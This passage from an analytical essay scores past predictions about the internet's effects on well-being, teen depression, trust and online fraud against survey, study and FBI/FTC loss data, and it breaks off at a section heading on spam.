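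"Internet addiction disorder" began in 1995 as a psychiatrist's joke. A year later the psychologist Kimberly Young seriously presented it as an emerging clinical disorder, using criteria adapted from those for pathological gambling. She classified 396 of her 496 volunteers as dependent, but had recruited some of the volunteers through notices aimed at avid internet users. The World Health Organization now recognises gaming disorder, and the American Psychiatric Association lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more study. Neither recognises addiction to the internet in general or to social media. The verdict is 0.5 because Young has so far been right only about gaming.

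Sherry Turkle, a professor at MIT, argued in *Alone Together* (2011) that people were coming to expect more from technology and less from each other. She gave no date or measure, and "expect less" could describe almost any change in friendship, so the prediction cannot be scored.

The psychologist Jean Twenge was more specific in *The Atlantic* in 2017, where she described American teenagers as "on the brink of the worst mental-health crisis in decades" and traced much of the decline in their mental health to their phones. Her claims about the crisis and its cause get different verdicts below.

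### What the expert canvassings expected

Respondents to the Pew and Elon canvassings were more hopeful. The hopeful answer was the most popular on each of the four questions below.

| Year of report | Prediction | Hopeful answer | Opposing answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | By 2014 the internet will greatly enlarge social networks, which will enhance trust | 39% | 20% | 27% challenged it |
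| 2010 | In 2020 I will see the internet as a positive force on my relationships | 85% | 14% | 1% did not respond |
| 2012 | In 2020 the effects on young people's minds will be helpful | 55% | 42% | 3% did not respond |
| 2018 | Digital life will help people's well-being more than harm it over the next decade | 47% | 32% | 21% expected little change |

The four questions differ too much for the percentages to form a proper trend. For instance, only the 2018 question had an answer for people who expected little change.

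The **2004 statement** (published in 2005) was mostly right about social networks and wrong about trust. Social networks grew, at least online. By 2014 most American internet users were on Facebook, and half of its adult users had more than 200 friends there. This half of the statement scores 0.8, because a Facebook friend can be someone the user barely knows. The trust half scores 0. In the General Social Survey, which has included the same question since 1972, about a third of Americans said in 2014 that most people can be trusted, no higher than in 2004 and well below the 46% of 1972.

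The 2010 item cannot be scored because each respondent made a forecast about their own relationships. Anderson and Rainie note in *The future of social relations* (2010) that technology experts are naturally inclined to find these tools useful, and several respondents mentioned meeting their spouse online.

A question about the general public needs a new criterion, such as whether more people say online communication has strengthened their relationships than say it has weakened them. When Pew asked American internet users in 2014, 67% said strengthened and 18% said weakened. The optimists would be right by that criterion but wrong by the time diaries. A scorer should report both results but count neither in the optimists' total, because nobody in the canvassing forecast either one.

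*Millennials will benefit and suffer due to their hyperconnected lives* (Anderson and Rainie, 2012) reports a canvassing of 1,021 people in autumn 2011. Respondents chose between two descriptions of teenagers and young adults in 2020, labelled "helpful" and "baleful." In the helpful one, young people were learning more and were better at finding answers to deep questions. In the baleful one, they did not retain information, lacked face-to-face social skills and could not think deeply. Both descriptions assumed that young people's brains would be "wired" differently from those of people over 35. Many who chose the helpful version said this was more a hope than their best guess, and Anderson and Rainie thought the real split was closer to 50-50.

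Both descriptions were too extreme. Average reading scores among 15-year-olds in OECD countries were no higher in 2018 than in 2009, which is hard to reconcile with young people learning more. But if the generation could not think deeply, we would expect scores to have collapsed, and they had not.

The best recent evidence on attention is similarly undramatic. *Social media and young people's mental health* (Pedro, 2026), a post on an education research blog, describes a study by Alva Tang and colleagues of 9,747 American children. When children used social media more than usual, they did very slightly worse two years later on tests of cognitive control, which includes keeping attention on a task (the standardised coefficient was about −0.06). Yet children who used social media more than *other* children had better cognitive control on average. Each description gets a score of 0.3.

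In 2011, Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist then at Texas A&M, wrote that "moral panic" over new media seemed to be wired into people, and that earlier panics had not brought down civilisation. Nobody can score that as a forecast, because civilisation could survive almost any amount of teenage depression.

The **2018 item** comes due in January 2028. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Well-Being in a Tech-Saturated World* lists Turkle, Carr and Metcalfe among the respondents and records that 92% of those who answered a follow-up question thought people could do something to reduce the harms. The item covers "people's overall well-being" without naming a country, and the choice of country is likely to decide the result. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) report in *World Happiness Report 2026* that happiness rose significantly in 79 countries and fell significantly in 41 between 2006–2010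 and 2023–2025. Among Western industrial countries, it fell significantly in fifteen and rose in four.

If those trends continue, the optimists will be right on a world average, and the pessimists will be right in the countries where most of the respondents live (79% were based in North America). A scorer should choose the population now. "People" more naturally means the whole world, and the change in average life evaluation between 2017 and 2027 is a reasonable measure. As with the 2019 question on democracy, this would show whether things got better or worse, but not what caused the change.

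### The forecasters who missed emotion

Jamais Cascio, who had argued against Carr about the internet and intelligence, told Elon University in October 2020 that he had "entirely missed" the internet's impact on emotion, and called this a notable failing of foresight work. He and his colleagues had thought of the internet as a technology of the mind, and had equated mind with intelligence. They also saw it as a way to find information, when people were using it mainly to interact. In Elon University's *New Imagining the Internet report*, he said the internet is good at spreading knowledge but "even better at manipulating emotion."

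The questionnaire he answered in 2009–10 also had no scenarios about mood, though one of its ten pairs was about intelligence and another was about relationships. A few respondents raised the subject anyway, and some of them predicted new syndromes that would be "variations of depression caused by the lack of meaningful quality relationships," according to Anderson and Rainie's 2010 report.

Cascio's admission applies only to professional futurists. Kraut's team had measured depression and loneliness among internet users more than ten years earlier. The futurists could have read that research, but by then the team had published its reassuring follow-up.

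### Depression, loneliness and trust since 2004

Twenge's claim about outcomes has held up fairly well. The main American survey of drug use and mental health asks teenagers aged 12 to 17 about symptoms of depression, so doctors' greater willingness to diagnose it does not directly affect the results. The share who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from 8.2% in 2011 to 12.8% in 2016 and 15.7% in 2019. Bilston, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age*, report that youth anxiety and depression roughly doubled over two decades.

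Other evidence fits her prediction less well. The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose by 57% between 2007 and 2018, but the increase began before most teenagers had smartphones. The depression figure peaked at 20.8% in 2021 and fell to 15.4% in 2024, even though teenagers kept using social media. The depression survey also goes back only to 2004, so it can't show that the crisis was the worst "in decades." The outcome score is 0.85.

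Haidt and Rausch report that loneliness at school increased between 2012 and 2018 in 34 of the 35 countries and territories with data from the OECD's PISA surveys in both years. The fall in young people's happiness was less widespread, and Helliwell and colleagues find it only in Western Europe and in a group made up of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other eight of their ten world regions have about 90% of the world's population.

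Trust also varies by country. Across 30 European countries between 2016 and 2024, trust in other people and in institutions fell most among young women, according to a chapter of the same report. But in Denmark, where people went online early, the share who trusted most others rose from about half around 1980 to nearly four-fifths by 2009. Going online does not have to reduce trust, although most of Denmark's rise came before smartphones.

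### Studies that follow teenagers for years

Long-term studies are better evidence than trends because researchers can check whether heavy use comes before the symptoms. The most detailed recent one, *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026), used yearly questionnaires from 1,195 young people in Melbourne. It compared the symptoms, a year later, of those who used social media for more than two hours a day and those who used it for less than one hour. It adjusted for earlier depression and anxiety, bullying, sleep, exercise, parental support and several other differences.

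Among heavier users, 6.3 more teenagers per 100 had high depressive symptoms than among lighter users (95% interval 2.7 to 9.9). Combined with the reported risk ratio, this implies rates of about 22 per 100 for lighter users and about 28 for heavier users. The gap was largest among girls aged 12 and 13, at 10.8 per 100 (2.7 to 18.9), with rates of about 15 and about 26. Estimates for older teenagers were about half the size of those for 12- and 13-year-olds. Among girls, social media use had almost no relationship with later anxiety.

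The teenagers reported their own use and mood, so a habit of answering gloomily could affect both measures. About 79% of them were missing at least one piece of data, which the researchers filled in statistically. The researchers also could not separate teenagers who never used social media from those who used it for under an hour, a distinction that matters for predicting what a ban would do.

Karolinska Institutet's *Social media use during adolescence not linked to later mental ill-health* (2026) describes a Swedish study with a different result. Researchers surveyed over 5,500 pupils aged 15 and 16 in 2017 and reached just over 3,000 of them again five years later. Those who had spent more time on social media had slightly more symptoms as young adults, but the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for earlier mental health and other differences.

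The two results are compatible. The Swedish pupils were past the ages at which the Australian team found the largest gap, and an effect that lasts a year could fade within five. Adjusting for mental health at 15 would also remove from the estimate any harm social media had done by then.

American evidence comes mostly from one large project, which recruited about 11,800 children aged 9 and 10. UCSF's *Yes, Social Media Might Be Making Kids Depressed* (2025) summarises an analysis led by Jason Nagata, which found that children's average social media use rose from 7 to 73 minutes a day over three years. Increases in a child's use came before increases in depressive symptoms, but increases in symptoms did not predict more use.

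In a newer analysis, Nagata and colleagues asked 11,279 of the children about compulsive use, such as failing to cut back or feeling restless offline. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, compulsive use and depressive symptoms tended to predict each other from year to year in the middle teens, especially among girls. Anxiety showed no such pattern. Average scores for compulsive use stayed around 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, so most of these teenagers were far from addicted. Tang's study used the same children, so the three analyses should not count as independent confirmations.

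British results are split too. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on social media and mental health* reports on more than 3,000 young people whose use researchers recorded when they were 11 and 14. Low to average use was only weakly related to their mental health problems three years on. PsyPost's *New large study finds little evidence that social media and gaming cause poor mental health* describes a study that surveyed pupils annually for three years from the age of 12 or 13. When a pupil spent more time than usual on social media, worry and low mood did not increase the following year. But Imperial College London's *Children's extended social media use linked to increased depression and anxiety* reports a link among pupils at 31 London schools.

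| Group followed | Age when researchers measured use | Time until outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, 1,195 | 12–18 | 1 year | More depression among heavier users, especially at 12–13 |
| Sweden, about 3,000 | 15–16 | 5 years | No link after adjustment |
| United States, about 12,000 | 9–13 | Yearly | More use came before more depression |
| United Kingdom, over 3,000 | 11 and 14 | 3 years | Little link for low to average use |

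How teenagers use social media may matter more than how long they use it. *Time Out*, a review of studies that measured something other than hours of use, found that compulsive use was associated with greater depressive symptoms in 13 studies but not in two others. But compulsive use is defined partly by distress, so some link with depression is almost guaranteed.

### What happens when people cut back

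Researchers can't ethically make teenagers use more social media, so they ask volunteers to use less. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomized reduction experiments with 1,491 participants. Those who cut back or quit scored 0.28 standard deviations lower on depression than the control groups, or 0.25 lower after an adjustment for unpublished studies (95% interval 0.10 to 0.41).

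An effect of 0.25 would move a typical participant from the 50th to about the 40th percentile of depressive symptoms. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had cut back would be less depressed 57% of the time, compared with 50% if cutting back did nothing. On a common depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, the difference would be a little over one point, assuming a standard deviation of about five. Clinicians usually look for a change of five points in a patient.

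The same effect looks larger when counted in cases. If scores follow a bell curve with 10% of people above a clinical threshold, as in the earlier example, moving everyone down by 0.25 standard deviations would leave about 6.3% above it. The ends of the interval would give 4.5% and 8.4%. This assumes that the most depressed people benefit as much as everyone else, which the ten trials don't establish.

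Nor do they say much about teenagers. The average participant was 24 years old, and three-quarters were women.

Several trials have found no effect. *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep* (Maerevoet, Van de Casteele et al., 2025) reports a Belgian experiment that limited 35 students to 30 minutes of social media a day for two weeks and compared them with 32 who carried on as usual. The limits did not improve their mental health. But a trial this small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or larger, nearly three times the estimate from the ten trials. The researchers also excluded people with current symptoms of depression, who had the most room to improve.

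A larger failure involved an influential 2018 experiment, in which Melissa Hunt and colleagues limited students to ten minutes a day on each of three platforms. The students became less lonely, and those who started out very depressed became less depressed. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes four attempts to repeat this, led by Andrea Howard of Carleton University. The first three recruited 644 young iPhone users and generally set a limit of 30 minutes a day. Participants' well-being did not improve, but only 10% of those with a time limit stayed under 30 minutes in even one week. In the fourth trial, which set a one-hour limit and included daily reminders, only two people met the target every day.

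If a tenth of a group cuts back and each of them gains the 0.25 that May and colleagues found, the group's average gain is 0.025. Researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. Howard's trials are good evidence that telling young adults to use less social media doesn't help them, but weak evidence about what would happen if people did use less.

Pooled results depend on which outcomes the researchers include. Ferguson, the psychologist who warned of moral panic in 2011, says in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* (2026) that three meta-analyses have found null or weak effects. His own, summarised by Maerevoet and colleagues, covered 27 studies and found an effect on well-being of 0.088, not distinguishable from zero. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) pooled 20 randomized trials and found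 a small benefit. May and colleagues looked only at depression, which seems to respond better than most other outcomes. In a 23-study review cited by Maerevoet and colleagues, 70% of the studies that measured depressive symptoms found an improvement.

The results of the ten trials in May's analysis also varied by more than chance would explain. Based on the published figures, the true effect in a new trial of this type could plausibly be anywhere from slightly harmful (−0.13) to substantially beneficial (0.69), so we should expect some null results even if cutting back helps on average. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) describes a trial that did find a benefit, but all its participants already had symptoms of depression and anxiety.

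### One report, two conclusions

The *World Happiness Report 2026* contains the fullest statement of the pessimists' case alongside chapters that are more cautious. Its editors began by asking Haidt and Rausch to make their argument, and then invited other researchers to respond. Haidt and Rausch call themselves the prosecution and present seven lines of evidence:

1. Surveys of young people
2. Surveys of parents, teachers and clinicians
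3. Internal company documents
4. Studies comparing people at one point in time
5. Studies following people over time
6. Reduction experiments
7. Natural experiments

Some of Haidt and Rausch's strongest evidence is about harms that can be shown without a statistical model. In an internal survey of Instagram users, 13% of those aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and 28% had witnessed bullying. Haidt and Rausch say that, as far as they know, no researcher disputes that millions of adolescents have experiences like these every year.

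The surveys of attitudes are weaker evidence of harm, because people may not know why they feel bad. In 2024, a quarter of American teenage girls told Pew that social media harmed their mental health, but 74% of teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch argue that these benefits are irrelevant to whether social media is safe, since many people would report benefits from alcohol too. That is a fair point about safety, but a forecast of the overall effect on well-being has to include both harms and benefits.

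The pattern is less uniform in other chapters. Among 15-year-olds in 47 countries, those who used the internet for communication, news, learning or creating content were more satisfied with their lives, while those who used it for social media, gaming or idle browsing were less satisfied. In Britain and Ireland, the difference in life satisfaction between girls with a strong sense of belonging at school and those with a weak one was four times the difference between light and heavy users of social media. In their chapter, Twenge and two colleagues found that the heaviest users were more likely than light users to be very dissatisfied with their lives, but also more likely to give their lives the highest possible rating.

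In another chapter, the result changed with the method. A simple comparison of Europeans who use the internet more and less showed no clear harm. The researchers then estimated the effect from differences in local internet speed, which affect how much people go online but have no obvious connection to their mood. This time, internet use appeared to lower well-being sharply among people born since the late 1990s and had almost no effect on people in their fifties. That result depends on internet speed not affecting happiness in any other way, which is doubtful if faster connections also go to places with better jobs.

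The editors conclude that heavy users are at risk, especially in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, and that heavy use is "an important part" of why young people there have become less happy. This goes further than the data in the chapter on international evidence, which describes the links between social media use and life satisfaction as too weak to account for the large drops.

Even official reviews can be hard to compare. In their chapter, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski examined three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports cited similar kinds of research, but fewer than 1% of their sources overlapped.

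### Why "unsafe" and "small" can both be true

A sceptic and a pessimist could both cite the Australian study correctly. The gap between heavy and light users is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists call small, but it also means that six more heavy users in every hundred have high depressive symptoms. If half of the roughly 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17 use social media for more than two hours a day, and the Australian estimate is causal and applies to them, social media would account for nearly 800,000 cases of high depressive symptoms, with an interval from 340,000 to 1.2 million.

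They may also be counting different things. A 14-year-old who receives a sexual message from a stranger may be badly frightened without being depressed a year later. Depression studies would miss that harm, while Haidt and Rausch count it as evidence that the product is unsafe. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If social media gives an isolated teenager friends and makes another hate her body, the average effect may be close to zero even though the second teenager is worse off.

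Sceptics can reply that the 800,000 figure assumes causation. Teenagers whose parents are divorcing, for example, might both use their phones more and become depressed, and no study can adjust for every such factor. Sceptics can also argue that the difference linked to school belonging is several times larger, yet nobody calls schools unsafe products. Whether a risk of this size is acceptable is a value judgment, so the claim that a product is "unsafe" should not be scored as a forecast.

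### How much of the rise social media explains

Twenge's causal claim was that *much* of the deterioration could be traced to phones. The Australian figures allow a rough check. Teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day were 1.29 times as likely to have high depressive symptoms. Suppose the share of American teenagers using it that much rose from 20% to 70% during the 2010s. The overall rate of depression would then rise by about 14%:

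(1 + 0.29 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.29 × 0.2) = 1.14

The actual rate rose from 8.2% in 2011 to 15.7% in 2019, an increase of about 91%, so social media would explain about 15% of the increase. With the ratio of 1.72 for girls aged 12 and 13, it would explain about a third. The 20% and 70% are guesses, but even an increase from 0% to 100% would explain less than a third with the first ratio.

These figures could be too high because the Australian link may not be entirely causal. They could also be too low because comparing individuals cannot detect how a teenager is affected when all her friends move online.

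Facebook reached American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, a natural experiment that let Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compare students at colleges with and without it. They found in 2022 that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health, and estimated that it could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. Whole colleges got Facebook together, so the estimate includes effects that spread among friends. But the students were older than the teenagers Twenge wrote about, and early Facebook had no algorithmic videos or smartphone app.

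Her causal claim gets 0.3 if "much" means at least half of the rise, and 0.6 if it means at least a fifth. Because the two readings lead to different verdicts, a scorer should report both scores and use the midpoint, 0.45, if a single number is needed.

### The verdicts

| Prediction | Camp | Outcome verdict | Causal verdict | Reason | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, 1996: internet addiction is a new clinical disorder | Pessimist | 0.5 | None made | Official recognition covers gaming only | Recognition of addiction to social media |
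| Kraut and colleagues, 1998: internet use makes people lonelier and more depressed | Pessimist | 0.2 | Nothing to explain | The effects had largely gone by the team's own follow-up | A reanalysis in which the harm persisted |
| Nie, 2000: people will deal with each other mainly at a distance | Pessimist | 0.85 | 0.5 | Time with friends in person fell by over 40% between 2003 and 2019 | A natural experiment on time spent with friends |
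| Turkle, 2011: people will expect less from each other | Pessimist | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | No date or measure | A criterion that Turkle accepted |
| Twenge, 2017: the worst teenage mental health crisis in decades, largely because of phones | Pessimist | 0.85 | 0.45 (0.3 strict, 0.6 lenient) | Depression nearly doubled, but social media probably explains less than half of the rise | A long trial that randomizes whole schools or towns |
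| 2004: the internet will greatly enlarge social networks | Optimist | 0.8 | Part of the outcome | Most internet users joined Facebook, but many ties there are loose | A count of close friends showing no increase |
| 2004: larger networks will enhance trust | Optimist | 0 | Nothing to explain | Trust did not rise | Nothing plausible |
| 2010: the internet will be a positive force on my relationships | Optimist | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Each forecast is about the respondent's own life | Replies from the original respondents |
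| 2012: effects on young people's minds will be helpful | Optimist | 0.3 | Nothing to explain | Reading scores did not rise | Good evidence that young people became better at answering hard questions |
| 2012: effects on young people's minds will be baleful | Pessimist | 0.3 | 0.5 | Time with friends fell, but reading did not collapse | Tests of attention repeated on each generation |
| Ferguson, 2012: fear of digital technology is a moral panic | Sceptic | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | He compared it with past panics and made no measurable forecast | A stated limit on how much harm he expected |
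| 2018: effect of digital life on well-being over the next decade | All three | Not due | Not due | Resolves in January 2028 | – |

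## Predictions about fraud and online crime, and what happened

Predictions about fraud look easier to score than predictions about happiness or trust, because victims lose money and government agencies publish the totals. The FBI's complaint center recorded losses of $17.8 million in 2001, its first full year. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists losses of $20.877 billion and 1,008,597 complaints for 2025. Recorded losses grew by a factor of more than 1,100, so 1990s predictions that online fraud would grow seem to have been right.

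That factor is misleading because the two totals measure different things. The 2001 total covers only fraud cases that the center referred to the authorities, according to the Internet Fraud Complaint Center's *IFCC 2001 Internet Fraud Report*, and only 16,775 of that year's 49,711 complaints concerned fraud. The 2025 total covers every complaint, including cryptocurrency scams that nobody could have reported in 2001. Online fraud has grown a great deal, but the size of the increase depends on the denominator the scorer uses.

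### Early warnings about swindlers and viruses

None of the fourteen statements in the 2004 canvassing was about fraud, so most of the predictions in this section come from individuals and government agencies. According to Elon University, Howard Rheingold, who popularised the term "virtual community," warned in *Newsweek* in 1993 that the gap between who people are and who they claim to be online "can lead to cybercads and charlatans" who cheat others.

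Rheingold was describing a danger, as Sunstein did with echo chambers, so his warning cannot be scored either. The danger was real, and Americans reported losing $929 million to romance and other confidence scams in 2025, according to the FBI. A lenient scorer could read "can lead to" as "will sometimes lead to" and give Rheingold a 1, but would then have to read every other "can" and "could" in the collection the same way, including those in optimistic predictions.

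Eric Schmidt, then chief technical officer of Sun Microsystems, was more definite, telling *The New York Times* in 1995 that viruses would be "an extraordinarily serious problem over the next few years." He said a criminal with a network could attack a million people, while one with a gun might attack one. In 2000 the ILOVEYOU virus spread by e-mail to millions of computers within days, and the Pentagon and the British parliament shut down their mail systems to stop it. Schmidt's prediction gets 0.9 instead of full marks because "extraordinarily serious" has no agreed threshold.

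Steven Bellovin and William Cheswick wrote in their 1994 book on firewalls that they were certain of one thing about the network security problem: "it won't go away." This prediction scores 1 so far, though it was a fairly easy one to make.

According to Elon University, most of the commentary from 1990 to 1995 expected malicious attacks. The sceptics tended to be people arguing against government regulation, such as key escrow, which would give the authorities access to encryption keys. Some of them may therefore have been trying to defeat a policy rather than forecast crime. Their motive doesn't affect the score, but it is a reason not to treat them as disinterested experts.

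### What the Federal Trade Commission expected

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, heard more than 70 experts over four days in November 1995. Its staff summarised the hearings in *Anticipating the 21st Century* (1996). The staff saw "strong evidence that 'next-tech' scams will increase" and expected these scams to be harder to detect and to track across borders. They also expected much online fraud to be "old hat," with crooks exploiting greed and loneliness as they always had.

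They based this partly on pay-per-call telephone lines, which swindlers had flocked to in the 1980s because the lines cost little to set up and could make a lot of money. The web had the same attractions. For $30 a month plus the cost of a computer and modem, a swindler could take orders from anywhere in the world.

This forecast gets 0.95. Scams increased. The costliest kind in 2025 was cryptocurrency investment fraud ($7.2 billion), which the FBI attributes largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. The methods are mostly old, such as offering fake investments, impersonating officials and selling goods that never arrive.

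In *Developing Consumer Protection Policy in a Digital Age*, Majoras (2006), then the agency's chairman, listed six of the 1996 report's main conclusions and said they had turned out to be correct. But none had a date or a number, and two were advice, such as the claim that consumer protection works best when government, business and consumer groups all take part. A scorer would drop the advice and code most of the rest as too vague.

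Majoras also admitted that the 1996 report had not foreseen spam, spyware or viruses. The next day, Mark (2006) wrote in *FTC Mulling Next-Gen Tech, Policy* that the experts of 1995 had correctly predicted that spam would get worse. Both could be right, since Majoras was assessing the staff's report and Mark was describing the hearings. Schmidt, however, had warned about viruses in the same year as the hearings.

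The FTC held new hearings in 2006, with more than 100 speakers. Its staff concluded in *Protecting Consumers in the Next Tech-ade* (2008) that the internet would remain "a fertile ground for fraud in the coming years." The prediction scores 1, although it only extended an existing trend.

Their discussion of social networks was less successful. They worried mainly about privacy, especially children's, and about identity theft. They warned that advertising on so many new channels would be difficult to monitor, but did not predict that social networks would become a leading route for scams. By 2025, nearly 30% of people who reported losing money to a scam to the FTC said it began on social media (*Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher*, 2026). More than 40% of those victims had ordered something they saw in an ad.

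Reported losses to scams that began on social media rose from $261 million in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025, about eight times as much, or about six and a half times after inflation. The 2025 total is incomplete because the agency collected no reports during that autumn's 43-day government shutdown. At the same daily rate, a full year would have come to about $2.4 billion, unless victims waited and reported later.

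### Why the totals are hard to read

Most victims never contact the authorities. The FTC cites a study by its economist Keith Anderson in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Companies' reports also omit some losses. The FBI counted only $32 million in ransomware losses in 2025, but says the figure normally excludes lost business and wages and that some victims report no amount.

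If 5% of victims reported every year, the totals would be far too low but the trend would be right. If the reporting rate rose from 2% in one year to 4% in another, reported losses would double even if fraud stayed the same.

The agencies have also changed what they collect. In a report on consumer fraud, the think tank Center for American Progress and the digital rights group CDT (2008) noted that the FTC's data included complaints from the Justice Department, Better Business Bureaus, the National Consumers League and 13 state attorneys general. If another state had started contributing complaints, the count would have risen without any new fraud.

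Average losses also need checking, because they can include people who lost nothing. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) gives the average victim's loss in 2024 as $19,372, but reports that only about 256,000 of nearly 860,000 complaints involved a loss. Dividing $16.6 billion by 256,000 gives about $65,000, so the published average must include complaints with no loss. The FBI's average for 2025, $20,699, is also the total divided by all complaints.

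#### Losses per internet user, after inflation

The table adjusts for inflation between 2005 and 2025, using American consumer prices, and for the growth in the number of adults online, using a rough estimate. The estimate for 2005 is 70% of adults, because a researcher at the FTC's 2006 hearings reported 63% for 2003 and 73% for 2006. The losses for 2005, like those for 2001, cover only the fraud cases that the center referred to the authorities. In 2005 it referred about 97,000 of 231,493 complaints.

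| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Losses in 2025 dollars | Adults online | Losses per user, 2025 dollars | Complaints per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 231,493 | $183 million | $302 million | 155 million | $1.95 | 1.5 |
| 2015 | 288,012 | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | 212 million | $7 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | 791,790 | $4.2 billion | $5.2 billion | 237 million | $22 | 3.3 |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20.9 billion | 257 million | $81 | 3.9 |

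Between 2005 and 2025, reported losses grew 114-fold, or 69-fold after adjusting for inflation and about 42-fold after also adjusting for the number of users. Part of that increase arises because the 2005 total included only losses from complaints that the center referred. If the other complaints had involved equally large losses on average, the 2005 total would be about 2.4 times as big, and the increase per user would be about 17-fold. Complaints per user rose only 2.6-fold.

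Increased reporting can't explain the rise in losses. Even on the lower figure, a dollar lost would have to be 17 times as likely to be reported to the FBI now as in 2005 for losses per user to have stayed level. If 5% of losses are reported today, only about 0.3% would have been reported then. But increased reporting could easily account for a 2.6-fold rise in complaints.

Whether a prediction came true therefore depends on the measure and the date. Suppose someone had predicted in 2005 that online crime would be worse for the typical user by 2015. That prediction would be false if judged by complaints per user, which fell slightly over the decade, but true if judged by losses per user, which rose by roughly 50% even using the larger 2005 total. By 2025, both measures were higher than in 2005.

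The mix of crimes changed as well. Business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into wiring them money, cost $3.0 billion in 2025. Excluding these losses, which fall mainly on businesses, reduces the loss per user from $81 to $69. In 2002 auction fraud made up 46% of the complaints that the Internet Fraud Complaint Center (2003) referred to the authorities. In 2025 non-payment, non-delivery, and credit card and cheque fraud accounted for less than 4% of losses, while fake investments accounted for 41%. The FBI now also tracks complaints that mention AI, which involved $893 million in losses.

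#### Crime that moved from other channels

Some online fraud would have happened anyway, by telephone or post. Many records count only online fraud, so a swindler who switches from phone calls to Facebook messages increases recorded internet crime even if the total amount of fraud stays the same. Scams on social media did not merely replace scams elsewhere, because total fraud losses reported to the FTC across all channels rose from about $3.3 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2024. But without social media, scammers might have found more victims by text message, so these totals can't be used to work out how much of the increase social media caused.

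Victim surveys are a better check because researchers ask a sample of the public about fraud through any channel, whether or not they reported it. In the FTC's surveys, 13.5% of American adults had been victims of the listed frauds in the year before the 2005 survey, compared with 10.8% in 2011 and 15.9% in 2017. The list of frauds changed between surveys, so the comparison is rough. Still, the share of victims was less than a fifth higher in 2017 than in 2005, while the losses the FBI reported had at least tripled, even using the larger 2005 total.

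The choice of end date also matters in the official crime survey for England and Wales. It estimated 3.4 million frauds in the year to March 2017, 3.2 million in the year to March 2024 and 4.2 million in the year to March 2025. Someone scoring a prediction with data up to March 2024 would conclude that fraud was no longer growing.

These surveys count victims, while large losses dominate the complaint totals. Both could be right if the share of people defrauded rose somewhat and victims lost much more money each. It is safe to say that online scams increased, as predicted, but the broader claim that the internet has made people much more likely to be defrauded rests only on a trend, which isn't enough to show causation.

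### Cybercrime in the trillions

The most widely quoted pessimistic numbers come from Cybersecurity Ventures, a research firm that publishes for the security industry. In 2016 it forecast that cybercrime would cost the world $6 trillion a year by 2021. In 2020 it forecast $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, or about 9% of world economic output.

Even a generous extrapolation from the American complaint total falls far short of the forecast. The United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, so losses at the same rate worldwide would total roughly $80 billion. If victims reported only 4.8% of losses, the true total would be about $1.7 trillion, a sixth of the forecast. That is probably too high, because people who lose their savings are more likely to report it than people who lose $40 on a pair of shoes.

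The firm can reply that its definition covers more than stolen money, including lost productivity, stolen intellectual property, the cost of repairing systems and harm to a company's reputation. Nobody measures all of these worldwide, so the forecasts cannot be scored, even though they have dates and precise numbers. A scorer who counted only money taken from victims would give them 0.

### Stoll and the missing way to pay

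Clifford Stoll wrote in a 1995 *Newsweek* column that there was no "trustworthy way to send money over the Internet," as quoted by Elon University. A year later, the FTC's staff also reported that no widely used, secure method existed, though one was under development. Both statements were fair descriptions of the situation at the time.

In *Silicon Snake Oil*, Stoll predicted that digital cash "certainly won't make inroads until it works without fraud," according to Elon University, and that most people would meanwhile keep mailing cheques or paying at the counter. About a sixth of American retail sales now take place online, and fraud has continued throughout.

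Shoppers needed only some assurance that they would not pay for fraud, whereas he had assumed they would wait for it to disappear. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, and card companies usually waive even that, so merchants and banks bear most of the loss.

Stoll did better if "digital cash" means only new electronic money. DigiCash, one of the systems he mocked, went bankrupt in 1998. Cryptocurrency later spread, but not without fraud. Complaints mentioning it account for $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. His forecast gets 0.2.

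FTC staff reported that the conventional wisdom was the opposite, that online shopping would take off once people had a reliable way to pay. This optimistic forecast scores 0.9.

Card fraud also looks different as a total than as a rate. In annual surveys by CyberSource, a payment company, online merchants in the United States and Canada estimated that they lost $1.5 billion to payment fraud in 2000 and $3.5 billion in 2012. But sales grew much faster, so fraud fell from 3.6% of online revenue to 0.9%. CyberSource sold fraud protection and had no commercial reason to understate the problem. Predictions that card fraud would grow and that online shopping would become safer were therefore both correct.

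### Gates and the end of spam

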